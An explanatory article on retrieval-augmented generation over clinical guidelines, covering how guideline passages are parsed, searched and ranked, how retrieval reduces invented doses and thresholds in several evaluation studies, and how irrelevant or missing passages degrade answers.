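# Retrieval-augmented generation over clinical guidelines: when it reduces invented protocols and when it adds noise

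## Clinical guidelines, retrieval and hallucinated protocols

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. In medicine the collection often consists of clinical guidelines, in which expert bodies set out how clinicians should diagnose and treat a condition. Without retrieval, a model relies on what it learned in training and can produce a dose or referral threshold that no guideline contains. If the prompt includes the right page, the model can copy the figure instead of recalling it. But the wrong page can mislead it, and in some experiments retrieval lowered accuracy.

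### What a guideline contains

Clinical guidelines are long, but the recommendation a clinician acts on is usually a sentence or a short list. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 9,611 words across 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes them for the British health service.

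BIGG-REC, a public database of guideline recommendations, includes one on when to treat postpartum haemorrhage, heavy bleeding after childbirth. Staff should begin first-response treatment when measured blood loss reaches 500 mL, or when it reaches 300 mL and the woman has any one abnormal sign: a pulse above 100 beats per minute, a systolic blood pressure below 100 mmHg, a diastolic pressure below 60 mmHg, or a shock index (pulse divided by systolic pressure) above 1. Whichever criterion is met first within 24 hours of birth applies, and staff should be especially vigilant in the first two hours. According to an attached remark, these figures are meant to trigger treatment, not only to classify cases. The recommendation contains eight numbers, and the "and" and "or"s that connect its conditions matter as much as the numbers do.

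Most recommendations also carry a strength, and many carry a grade for the evidence behind them. The usual scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Under the requirements in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, a panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It also decides whether to recommend for or against the treatment, and whether to make the recommendation strong or conditional (also called weak). Certainty and strength are separate judgements, so a panel may recommend a treatment only weakly despite high-quality evidence. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a locally advanced lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove, which extends life by a few months but brings considerable harm and burden. Strength does tend to increase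 with certainty, and Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advise panels to generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

A single verb often conveys the strength of a recommendation. NICE uses "offer" where the evidence of benefit is clear and strong and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. The *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines* use "we recommend" and "we suggest", and the American *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* uses "clinicians should" and "clinicians can consider". A paraphrase that turns "consider" into "offer" changes the recommendation, even if every drug name and number is right.

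Recommendations also specify whom they apply to and any exceptions. NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline* tells committees that a strong recommendation against a treatment may carry a caveat for the few people who could benefit, and that they should describe those people as specifically as possible. Some exceptions are lists of warning signs. A World Health Organization (WHO) passage on magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents and treats seizures in pregnancy, tells staff to withhold or delay it if the woman is taking fewer than 16 breaths a minute, has no knee reflexes, or has produced less than 30 mL of urine an hour over the preceding four hours.

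NICE guidelines usually omit doses, contraindications and monitoring by design, leaving them to the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British reference on medicines. There are exceptions, such as tables for prescribing antibiotics. A model that attributes a dose to a NICE guideline may therefore be inventing the attribution even when the dose is correct.

These details are hard for a model to reproduce exactly. Training adjusts its parameters to predict the next piece of text well, but does not store each guideline under its publisher and year. The training text is likely to contain several editions of the same recommendation, versions from different countries, and summaries that omit the exceptions, all in nearly the same words. In the haemorrhage criteria, the figure 100 is both the upper limit for pulse and the lower limit for blood pressure. A sentence that swaps the two,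 or says 14 days instead of 14 hours, reads as fluently as the correct one, so readers cannot rely on fluency to spot the error.

### From document to answer

RAG systems have different components but mostly follow the same sequence. The two examples here are the system Lewis and colleagues built over the NICE guidelines and MAM-AI (Ren, 2026), an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device.

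The first step, before anyone asks a question, is parsing the guidelines. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, so a program has to work out which ones form a heading, a table cell or a footnote. If it gets this wrong, a dose can lose the column header that identified the patients it applied to. Ren used a machine-learning model of page layout to recover tables and headings from PDFs. Lewis and colleagues avoided PDFs by converting NICE's own structured files to a plain format that keeps headings, lists and tables.

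Next, the program cuts each document into passages, or chunks, which it will later search. Lewis and colleagues cut at the main headings. They split any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) at a subheading or paragraph break, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. The 300 guidelines became 10,195 passages. Ren also cuts at headings and attaches to each passage the titles of the sections above it. The magnesium passage, for example, lists three warning signs after the words "Withhold or delay the drug if", and only the attached title identifies the drug.

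An embedding model then converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in Ren's system), such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The same model converts each question. The program multiplies the question's vector with each passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the products; if all vectors have length one, a larger total means a closer match. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a question about catheter-directed thrombolysis, in which doctors deliver a clot-dissolving drug through a tube, for a patient whose symptoms have lasted a month. They give the NICE recommendation on that treatment a similarity of 0.95 and a passage on hormone replacement therapy 0.15. The search finds the right recommendation, but it covers only people whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so it excludes this patient. Similarity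 measures shared subject matter, so the model that writes the answer has to compare a month with 14 days.

Embeddings can blur rare terms and exact names, so many systems run a keyword search alongside. The standard formula is BM25, which scores a passage D for a question Q by adding up, over each word q of the question:

IDF(q) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

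Here f is the number of times q occurs in D. The constant k₁ limits how much further repetitions add, and b sets how strongly the formula marks down long passages, which contain more words of every kind. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures rarity:

IDF(q) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

where N is the number of passages and n the number that contain q. In a collection of 10,195 passages, a drug name that occurs in 10 of them gets a weight of about 6.9, and a word that occurs in 5,000 gets about 0.7. One match on the drug name thus counts for nearly ten matches on the common word. What BM25 cannot do is recognise that "severe bleeding" and "haemorrhage" mean much the same.

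The program now has two ranked lists and must merge them. It cannot simply add the scores, because the vector totals lie between −1 and 1 while BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, discard the scores and keep only the ranks:

score(passage) = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + rank in that list)

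Suppose someone asks when to withhold magnesium sulfate. One passage is a general section on high blood pressure in pregnancy, and another lists the warning signs.

| Passage | Rank by embedding | Rank by BM25 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 | 0.0303 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |

B comes out ahead, although neither search ranked it first, because of the constant 60. Without it, rank 1 would score three times as much as rank 3 (1 against 1/3). With it, rank 1 scores only about 3% more (1/61 against 1/63), so one list's top result cannot easily override the other list. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study, which indicated that it was close to the best value and that the exact value was not critical.

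If a system cuts each list short and gives a passage nothing for a list it is missing from, an exact match on a drug name can rank too low. A passage that comes first in the keyword list but is absent from the embedding list scores 1/61, or 0.0164, less than a passage that comes 61st in both (2/121, or 0.0165). Lewis and colleagues use a weighted version, which multiplies each list's contribution by a preset weight. With weights of 0.9 for embeddings and 0.1 for BM25, the order in the table reverses, with A scoring 0.0161 and B 0.0159.

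Many systems then rerank the best candidates. The embedding model encodes each passage in advance, separately from the question. A reranker processes the question and passage together and scores how likely the passage is to answer the question. This is more precise but much slower, so the program applies it only to the passages at the top of the merged list.

The top k passages go into the prompt with the question. Ren inserts three, on a device where the model is limited to 4,096 tokens of context. Lewis and colleagues insert ten. A larger k makes the prompt more likely to include the right passage, but it also adds more distractors, which are passages that resemble the question but do not help answer it.

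Finally, the model generates the answer. In the NICE system, it is instructed to use only the supplied text and to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." if nothing there is relevant. This instruction is only text in the prompt, and nothing in the process enforces it. The model's parameters influence every token along with the passages, so a figure in the answer can come from its training instead of the guidelines. Lewis and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 where they could. This makes answers more repeatable, but the model can still produce the same invented threshold each time.

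### Hallucinated protocols and other errors

A hallucinated protocol is a dose, threshold, step, recommendation or reference that a model presents as guideline content although the guideline does not contain it. For example, a model asked about magnesium sulfate might add "or if the pulse exceeds 120" to the three warning signs and attribute the addition to the WHO passage. A citation of a section that does not exist is also a hallucinated protocol.

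Several other errors look like invented protocols but have different causes. An outdated recommendation comes from a real guideline that a newer one has replaced. According to *Global health agencies issue new recommendations to help end deaths*, an announcement from the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO), the usual criterion for postpartum haemorrhage was a loss of 500 mL or more. WHO, FIGO and the International Confederation of Midwives now also advise action at 300 mL with abnormal vital signs. A model that gives only the 500 mL criterion is repeating outdated guidance rather than inventing a protocol.

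A recommendation from another country's guideline can be current and still be wrong for the patient. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) lists 130–139 mmHg systolic or 80–89 diastolic as stage 1 hypertension, while NICE sets the threshold for clinic readings at 140/90. A patient in Leeds with a clinic reading of 134/84 would have hypertension by the American criterion but not by the British one. Mixed collections such as Ren's, which contains WHO, British and Tanzanian documents, make this error more likely.

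An answer can be unsafe because of what it omits, even if every statement in it is true. For example, if an answer gives the breathing and reflex criteria for magnesium sulfate but leaves out urine output, a midwife who relies on it may give the drug to a woman whose kidneys are not clearing it.

These errors need different remedies. Retrieving the guideline text can prevent an invented protocol if the search finds the right passage. It corrects an outdated threshold only if someone has updated the collection, and a threshold from another country only if the system can tell which country's guidance applies. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is complete, since a model can have three warning signs in its prompt and still list only two.

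### Factuality, faithfulness and completeness

The word "hallucination" often covers failures of two different standards, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is whether a statement is medically true, whatever its source. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had clinicians mark a statement as factual if it agreed with an expert's answer or with established medical knowledge, and as non-factual if it contradicted them or seemed implausible or impossible to verify. Faithfulness is whether an answer stays within what the supplied passages support. Ren counts two kinds of failure: contradiction, where the answer conflicts with the passages, and unsupported addition, where it makes a clinical claim that has no basis in them. Omissions and refusals do not count, because they contain no invented claims. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time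 Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review of health care systems, counts checking an answer against an outside reference as a test of faithfulness only if the check also links the answer to the retrieved evidence.

Two cases show how far the standards can diverge.

A midwife asks whether to begin treatment for a woman who has lost 350 mL of blood and has a pulse of 115. The search returns a passage from an older guideline that sets the threshold at 500 mL, and the model answers that the loss is not yet a haemorrhage. The answer is faithful to the passage, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The answer is wrong under current guidance and delays treatment.

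A general practitioner asks which drug to start for high blood pressure. The search returns a NICE passage that recommends a calcium-channel blocker and gives no dose. The model answers "amlodipine, 5 mg once a day", the usual starting dose. The answer is true but unfaithful to the passage, because the dose came from the model's training. If the model adds "according to NICE", the answer also contains a hallucinated protocol, even though the treatment is correct.

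Factuality matters most to the patient, while faithfulness matters to anyone who has to check the answer. A reader can confirm a supported claim by opening the retrieved passage, but has to look elsewhere to confirm an unsupported one.

Neither standard penalises omissions, so evaluators add a third, completeness, which is the share of the essential facts that an answer contains. Kim and colleagues call these facts must-have statements and distinguish them from nice-to-have statements, which are useful but optional. If the must-have statements are the three warning signs for magnesium sulfate and an answer gives two, its completeness is two thirds. Kim and colleagues also score whole responses. A response counts as complete only if it fully covers every must-have statement, and as factual only if every statement they evaluated in it is factual. One error therefore makes a long answer fail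 on factuality, so scores for whole responses run lower than scores for single statements and cannot be compared with them.

### Measuring the search

Separate measures assess the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant passages in the collection that the search returned. Coverage at k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports. Kim and colleagues count a passage as relevant only if it fully or partly supports a must-have statement, so a passage on the right disease that contains none of the needed facts is irrelevant.

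For example, a question might have five must-have statements and a collection that holds three relevant passages. The search returns four passages. One supports statements 1 and 2, another supports only statement 2, and the other two support none of the statements. Precision is 2/4 (50%), recall is 2/3 (67%), and coverage is 2/5 (40%) because the second relevant passage repeats what the first supplied. Kim and colleagues add the miss rate, the proportion of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant. This question would not count as a miss, although the search found no support for three of the five statements.

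"Recall" is also used more loosely. Lewis and colleagues define Recall@k as the proportion of questions for which the one correct passage appears among the top k results. They produced the questions by giving a language model one guideline passage at a time and asking it to write a question that the passage answers. A search can therefore score close to 100% and still miss information a clinician needs, because a real question may require a drug choice from one section, an exception from another and a monitoring rule from a different guideline. Coverage falls when any of these is missing.

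## Grounding: evidence that guideline passages reduce invented recommendations

The most direct way to test retrieval is to ask a model the same questions with and without guideline passages in the prompt and compare how much it invents. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) did this with the German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They found hallucinations in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. Studies of British, American and other German guidelines also found large gains, but they measured different things, and nearly all took their questions from the guidelines that the system then searched.

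### Five models with and without one guideline

The oral cancer guideline is a 156-page PDF from March 2021. It belongs to S3, Germany's highest guideline class, which requires systematic searches for evidence and a formal consensus process. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician wrote 50 questions on it, with topics ranging from risk factors to rehabilitation. Of these, 22 asked for facts, 17 asked for the strength or evidence grade of a recommendation, 6 asked for a clinical decision, and 5 described a patient. Two reviewers took a reference answer to each question from the guideline.

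Vollmer and colleagues gave the questions to five base models. In the retrieval condition, a program searched the guideline by embedding and by BM25, merged the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion, reranked the top 20 passages and put the best five into the prompt. In both conditions, the models had the same instructions to refer to current guidelines and to give recommendation grades where possible.

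Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged every answer. It received the question, the reference answer and the response, but not which model or condition produced it. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination wherever a claim contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or fabricated specifics. Because the judge never received the retrieved passages, this flag measures factuality, not faithfulness to those passages.

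| Model | Parameters | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Hallucination without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion (3 billion active) | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
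| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | undisclosed | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |

The judge flagged 106 of 250 answers without retrieval and 10 of 250 with it. Flagged answers fell sharply for every model, including the two that were already accurate. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, but the confidence intervals for DeepSeek and GPT-5 include zero, so their gains could be due to chance.

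A ceiling effect explains part of the difference between models, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that starts at 4.18 can gain at most 0.82 points, while one that starts at 3.40 can gain 1.60. The ceiling probably does not explain everything, because Mistral and Qwen3 closed nearly 60% of the gap to a perfect score and GPT-OSS about half, whereas DeepSeek and GPT-5 closed less than 40%. With retrieval, all five models ended within 0.14 points of each other.

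The models' relative strength changed with the questions. Vollmer and colleagues added 25 questions from the same guideline, and two surgeons checked the questions against it. On these, DeepSeek started at 3.68, below Qwen3, and gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral and GPT-OSS. GPT-5 gained 0.64, and this time every model's gain was statistically significant. Hallucination fell from 32% to 1%.

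In one oracle condition, DeepSeek received the correct guideline section directly. Its accuracy rose from 4.44 with ordinary retrieval to 4.96, recovering most of the points it had been losing, and the judge flagged no hallucinations. This result comes from one model on one guideline, but it suggests that the search caused much of the remaining error.

A pilot on a second guideline, for jaw necrosis (the death of jaw bone) in patients who take drugs that slow bone loss, gave similar results. On 20 questions, accuracy rose by 1.07 points and hallucination fell from 40% to 4%. Vollmer and colleagues call the result preliminary because the pilot used the same search system and judge, and the guideline comes from the same surgical specialty. Still, the pilot makes it less likely that the first result depended on some peculiarity of the oral cancer guideline.

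### How much weight the 42% and the 4% can bear

Vollmer and colleagues had planned to rely on human experts. Three oral and maxillofacial surgeons rated the answers without being told which system had written each one. Citations revealed which answers came from a system with the guideline, so the team deleted all citations and references to supplied text before a second round of rating. The surgeons then guessed whether the model had used the guideline for each answer, and they were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, where chance would give 50%.

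A rater who knows which answers were generated with the guideline may score them higher for that reason. The ratings in this study were also unstable. The surgeons gave a custom version of ChatGPT with guideline access a mean accuracy of 3.80 in the first round and 4.78 in the second, a larger difference than the 0.64 points that retrieval added. Vollmer and colleagues therefore did not base their causal conclusions on the human scores, although those scores showed almost the same gain (0.61) in the second round.

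The evidence for the accuracy of the language model that took over as judge is its agreement with the surgeons. Its accuracy scores were within one point of theirs for 95.7% of 650 answers. But the surgeons could tell the conditions apart, and if their expectations inflated the scores of retrieval answers, a judge that agreed with them could have the same bias. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

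Automated judges tend to prefer long answers, but that bias does not explain the gain, because retrieval made answers shorter, at 264 words on average against 484. After adjustment for length, the accuracy gain was still 0.48 points and the fall in hallucination remained large. Length probably did raise the 42% figure, because a 484-word answer has more room for the one false claim that gets it flagged. The instruction to give recommendation grades probably raised it too, since a model without the guideline has to remember the grade or guess it.

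A more serious difficulty is that the surgeons' first round gave quite different hallucination rates. Without retrieval, they flagged 1.3% of Mistral's answers, 4.0% of DeepSeek's, 5.3% of Qwen3's and 10.0% of GPT-OSS's. They flagged 7.3% of answers from the custom ChatGPT with the guideline, a higher rate than for three of the four models without it. The judge later flagged 36% of Mistral's answers and 64% of Qwen3's. A narrower definition in the first round cannot explain the difference, because the surgeons' definition also covered invented citations.

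The surgeons' standard also seems to have changed. In the second round they flagged 16.5% of all 650 answers, more than for any single system in the first. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later measure as replacing the earlier one but do not explain the gap. The 42% figure therefore depends heavily on who judges the answers and how strictly. The fall is better supported, because one judge applied the same definition to both conditions and found a decrease in all five models and on both guidelines.

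Vollmer and colleagues give most weight to measures that a program computes from the search logs, which no judge can bias. The search had a recall of 92% at five passages. The rate at which answers cited a place that occurred in their retrieved passages rose from 0% without retrieval to between 51% and 89% with it, depending on the model. The 0% was certain in advance, because a model that receives no passages cannot cite a place in them. Neither measure counts false statements, so the evidence on invented content is the judge's flag.

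### Faithfulness in a model that never saw the passages

The highest scores with retrieval come from the NICE system described in the previous section. Lewis and colleagues tested it on 70 questions with reference answers, which they compiled by hand from the guidelines. The five models they ran scored between 98.3% and 99.5% on faithfulness with retrieval, and between 34.8% and 59.6% without it. Lewis and colleagues describe the gain as a dramatic reduction in hallucinations.

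A judging model, GPT-4.1-Mini, splits an answer into separate statements and checks whether each can be inferred directly from the context. The score is the share of statements that can. For a system with retrieval, the context is the set of passages in its prompt. A model that answers from memory has no such passages, so the judge can only compare its statements with guideline text that the model was never given.

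Such a model can therefore score low because of true statements that the guideline text omits, like the amlodipine dose in the previous section, which count against it as much as inventions do. O4-Mini's 34.8% does not mean that two thirds of what it wrote was false. The ranking also differs from what a test of medical knowledge would probably produce, since O4-Mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, came last, behind Meditron3-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters that scored 43.0%. The score may depend more on how much an answer adds to the guideline text than on how much the model knows.

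The scores with retrieval are easier to interpret, since there the passages were in the prompt and the model had instructions to keep to them. O4-Mini lost points on only three of its 70 answers, and Lewis and colleagues print all three:

- An answer on thyroid tests was correct. The judge misread the indentation of the guideline and marked down a supported statement.
- An answer on artificial urinary sphincters told clinicians to plan monitoring of the upper urinary tract before the operation. The guideline recommends monitoring after it.
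- An answer on mirror therapy after stroke said "offer" where the guideline says "consider".

The third error changes the strength of a recommendation, and it lowered that answer's score by a tenth. An average over statements gives such a change no more weight than a mistake in a minor detail.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.9% from memory, 88.3% when it could search the NICE website, and 99.1% with the full system's retrieved passages.

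Seven clinicians from the British health service also rated the answers of two models with retrieval. They scored GPT-4.1 at 98.7% for accuracy and O4-Mini at 96.6%. On average, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers as unsafe and three of O4-Mini's. The main reason was omission, such as an incomplete list of criteria for cancer screening, rather than invention. Faithfulness scores do not capture omissions. The clinicians' ratings suggest that the system works well on these questions, but they did not rate any answers written without retrieval, so we cannot tell how much of that is due to retrieval.

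The questions also suited the search, since each had its answer in a single guideline. With ten passages in the prompt, the search found everything relevant for all 70 questions. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the system would refuse a question that no guideline covers.

### Errors that remain with the guideline in reach

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), neurologists in Düsseldorf, used stricter marking in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. They chose five clinically relevant points from each of 13 recent American Academy of Neurology guidelines. For each point they wrote one question that asked for the knowledge directly and one that described a hypothetical patient, 130 questions in all. Each model answered every question four times. Two neurologists marked each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which model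 wrote it, and a third settled disagreements. "Wrong" covered answers that missed the question or were incorrect, highly incomplete or potentially dangerous.

In 2024, Masanneck and colleagues tested seven models answering from memory. The best, GPT-4o, gave 60% correct answers and 12% wrong ones. Giving GPT-4o a searchable store of 13 guidelines raised correct answers to 87% and cut wrong ones to 4%. A different model that searched the web reached 67% correct and 11% wrong, not significantly better than GPT-4o from memory. Its errors depended heavily on the search results, which included older documents and guidelines that contradicted each other.

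Retrieval also made answers more consistent. GPT-4o answered each of the 130 questions four times, and the number of questions on which its answers received different marks fell from 33 without the guidelines to 15 with them.

GPT-4o fabricated at least part of a reference in 42% of its answers from memory and in 14% with the guideline store. The system that searched the web did so in one of 520 answers, but it gave far fewer correct answers than GPT-4o with the guidelines. A real reference therefore does not guarantee that the recommendation next to it is right.

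The benefit was smaller for patient cases than for knowledge questions. With the guideline store, GPT-4o answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly and 82% of the case questions, so it failed more than twice as often on cases. Masanneck and colleagues attribute this to the search, because a patient description shares fewer words with a guideline than a direct question does. Their study design can't rule out that the model instead had more difficulty reasoning about the cases.

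Vollmer and colleagues found a similar drop from easy to hard questions in their first round. The custom ChatGPT with the guideline fell from 4.46 to 3.54, while the models without access scored about the same on both.

Masanneck and colleagues describe several errors that retrieval can introduce or fail to prevent. A system can find the right guideline but omit that a recommended treatment is off-label (not approved by regulators for that use). It can repeat an outdated dosage threshold from a retrieved document. In one answer, the model said no further input was needed because the retrieved guideline "looks good", and gave none of the specifics the question asked for. Answers from the model's memory could contain worse kinds of error. One gave the minimum body temperature for diagnosing brain death as 32°C, when the guideline requires 36°C.

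When the search is poor, retrieval still improves the answers a lot, but they remain unsatisfactory. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist marked the answers on a three-point scale similar to the one in the neurology study.

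| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without retrieval | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Mixtral 8×22B with retrieval | 56.6% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with retrieval | 64.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 70.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Retrieval nearly tripled the number of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested both with and without it. The best system was fully correct on only seven questions in ten. The differences among the four systems with retrieval were not statistically significant, so it is unclear from this study which model uses the passages best.

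One author reviewed the 50 wrong answers from these four systems. In 40, the search failed to supply text that addressed the question. It confused surgery to clear a narrowed carotid artery with stenting, returned tables that parsing had made unreadable, or found only part of the information needed. In eight, the model misread adequate text or went beyond it, for example by giving the wrong age threshold for surgery to relieve pressure on the brain after a stroke. The other two errors came from badly phrased questions.

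Vach and colleagues then measured the search separately on 384 questions that a language model had written from single passages. Their embedding search put the source passage in its top five for 74.7% of the questions, compared with 82.0% for BM25, though a difference of that size could be chance. In the oral cancer study, which combined embedding search with BM25 and added a reranker, recall was 92%. The two studies used different questions and documents, so their recall figures are only roughly comparable, but the study with the better search also had far fewer errors.

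A model can invent a threshold even when the search is perfect. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that advises when to test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. A team in Singapore compared the tool with five junior clinicians on 44 fictional cases that the team had written. The tool's advice agreed with European or American guidelines in 95.5% of its runs. The clinicians reached 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could consult references. The study did not test a model without retrieval, so it did not measure the effect of retrieval.

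One of the tool's two failures involved a 55-year-old man with a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. The retrieved text from the European guideline gave 3.0 as the most common threshold and advised repeating the test after a few weeks if the value was moderately elevated. The model had both statements in its prompt but treated 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended the repeat test. With the American guideline it also called the value elevated, although nothing in the retrieved text supported that. The team ran the case five times and got the same wrong advice each time.

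### Questions written from the guideline being searched

Vollmer and colleagues compare their result with a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. It pooled studies that compared language models with retrieval against baseline language models on clinical tasks, and found an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of others, and the odds ratio is the odds with retrieval divided by the odds without it. For a baseline model that is right 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.35 would raise the odds from 1.5 to about 2.0, which corresponds to being right 67% of the time.

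The pooled studies used different tasks and sources. In one, Zakka and colleagues combined a web browser with a collection of medical texts and guidelines and found an 18% increase in factuality over ChatGPT, according to Lewis and colleagues. The pooled figure of 1.35 is therefore an average benefit across a mixture of clinical uses, not an estimate of how far guideline passages reduce invented recommendations.

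The guideline studies found much larger effects. Calculated roughly from the studies' counts, the odds ratios are about 4.3 for GPT-4o in the neurology study and 5.4 for GPT-4o-mini in the German neurovascular study. The studies measured success differently, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. In both studies, doctors wrote the questions from the documents that the system then searched, which may be the reason.

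Test questions written from the guidelines make retrieval easier. The answer is certain to be in the collection, which is not true of the questions clinicians ask on a ward, and a question may share wording with its source passage. The gap between knowledge and case questions in the neurology study is consistent with this. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge that their document system may have had a slight advantage because it could search only the guidelines it was tested on.

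The marking can also favour retrieval. When the reference answer comes from the guideline, a model can lose points for sound advice based on another country's guideline or on newer evidence. The oral cancer guideline dates from 2021 and the models answered in 2025 and 2026, so some of the contradictions the judge flagged could be sound advice. Vollmer and colleagues do not report how many.

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) presents a set of Swedish medical tests, including one drawn from the clinical examination for doctors. On that test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.15% without retrieval and 65.57% with retrieval over medical texts, though the second score covers only 488 of the questions. Moëll and colleagues point out that, as makers of the benchmark, they knew what kinds of question it contained and could add texts tailored to answer them. In their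 view, the experiment shows only that one can add context that answers specific questions, not that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use.

The two scores also appear to cover different sets of questions. A score of 52.15% is impossible on 488 questions, because 254 correct answers give 52.05% and 255 give 52.25%. It matches 279 correct answers out of 535, the size of the full examination. The 47 questions missing from the retrieval run could account for some of the difference between the scores.

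How serious the objection is depends on what a study claims. If a hospital wants its staff to follow one particular guideline accurately, questions written from that guideline are a reasonable test, and a model that invents a recommendation grade has failed at the task. The paired design of Vollmer and colleagues supports the limited claim that retrieval helps with this task. None of these studies shows that retrieval would help as much with questions that doctors bring from practice, some of which have no answer in the collection. Results are less favourable on examinations that were not written from the searched texts, which are a harder test.

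A review of language models in dementia care provides only weak evidence against these gains. In *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) conclude that retrieval improved usability without improving accuracy, but only one of the 11 studies they included tested a system with retrieval. That system, ADQueryAid, combines GPT-4 with search over material from the Alzheimer's Association. Twenty caregivers gave it 83.8 points on a chatbot usability questionnaire and gave ChatGPT-3.5 72.5.

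That experiment changed the model as well as adding retrieval, so it could not isolate the effect of either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* also notes that the outcomes were self-reported. Caregivers can find an answer informative without checking it against a guideline, so the experiment seems to have left accuracy unmeasured rather than shown that it did not improve. The second null result that Adiniaev and colleagues cite concerns better prompts, not retrieval. Those prompts made caregiving advice more relevant and easier to act on, but no more accurate. Only two of the 11 studies counted hallucinations, and the one with retrieval was not among them.

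## Noise: what irrelevant and missing passages do to an answer

In the guideline studies described so far, doctors wrote nearly all the questions from the document that the system then searched, so that document contained the needed passage. Kim and colleagues took their questions from patients and from examination practice, and searched a large general medical library. Nearly four in five of the retrieved passages were no help, and both models they tested gave slightly worse answers with the passages than without.

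Noise here means both irrelevant passages in the prompt and relevant passages missing from it. A system puts a fixed number of passages in the prompt, so each irrelevant one takes a place that a relevant one could have had.

### Four kinds of noise

Suppose a doctor asks which drug to start for high blood pressure in a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant. NICE's guideline on hypertension in pregnancy advises doctors to consider labetalol first. The search can go wrong in four ways:

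- It returns an off-topic passage, such as one on ocular hypertension, which is raised pressure inside the eye.
- It returns a passage on the right topic without the needed fact, such as one on how often to measure blood pressure during pregnancy.
- It returns a passage for another population. NICE's general guideline on hypertension recommends an ACE inhibitor or a related drug for most adults under 55 who are starting treatment, but ACE inhibitors can harm the fetus.
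- It never returns the passage on labetalol, so the model has to answer from memory or from whatever else came back.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which distractors lowered the quality of answers but random passages did not. It also cites evidence that irrelevant passages from a strong search system mislead models more than those from a weak one, which makes sense because a strong system's mistakes look more like the right passage. A better search should return fewer distractors, but the ones that remain may be harder for the model to reject.

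*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) defines distractors as passages that resemble the question without supporting the answer. The passages on measuring blood pressure and on ACE inhibitors both fit this definition, but the difference between them matters for guidelines. The blood pressure passage leaves the question unanswered, which a careful model can notice. The ACE inhibitor passage gives a complete recommendation from the right publisher, but for a different patient.

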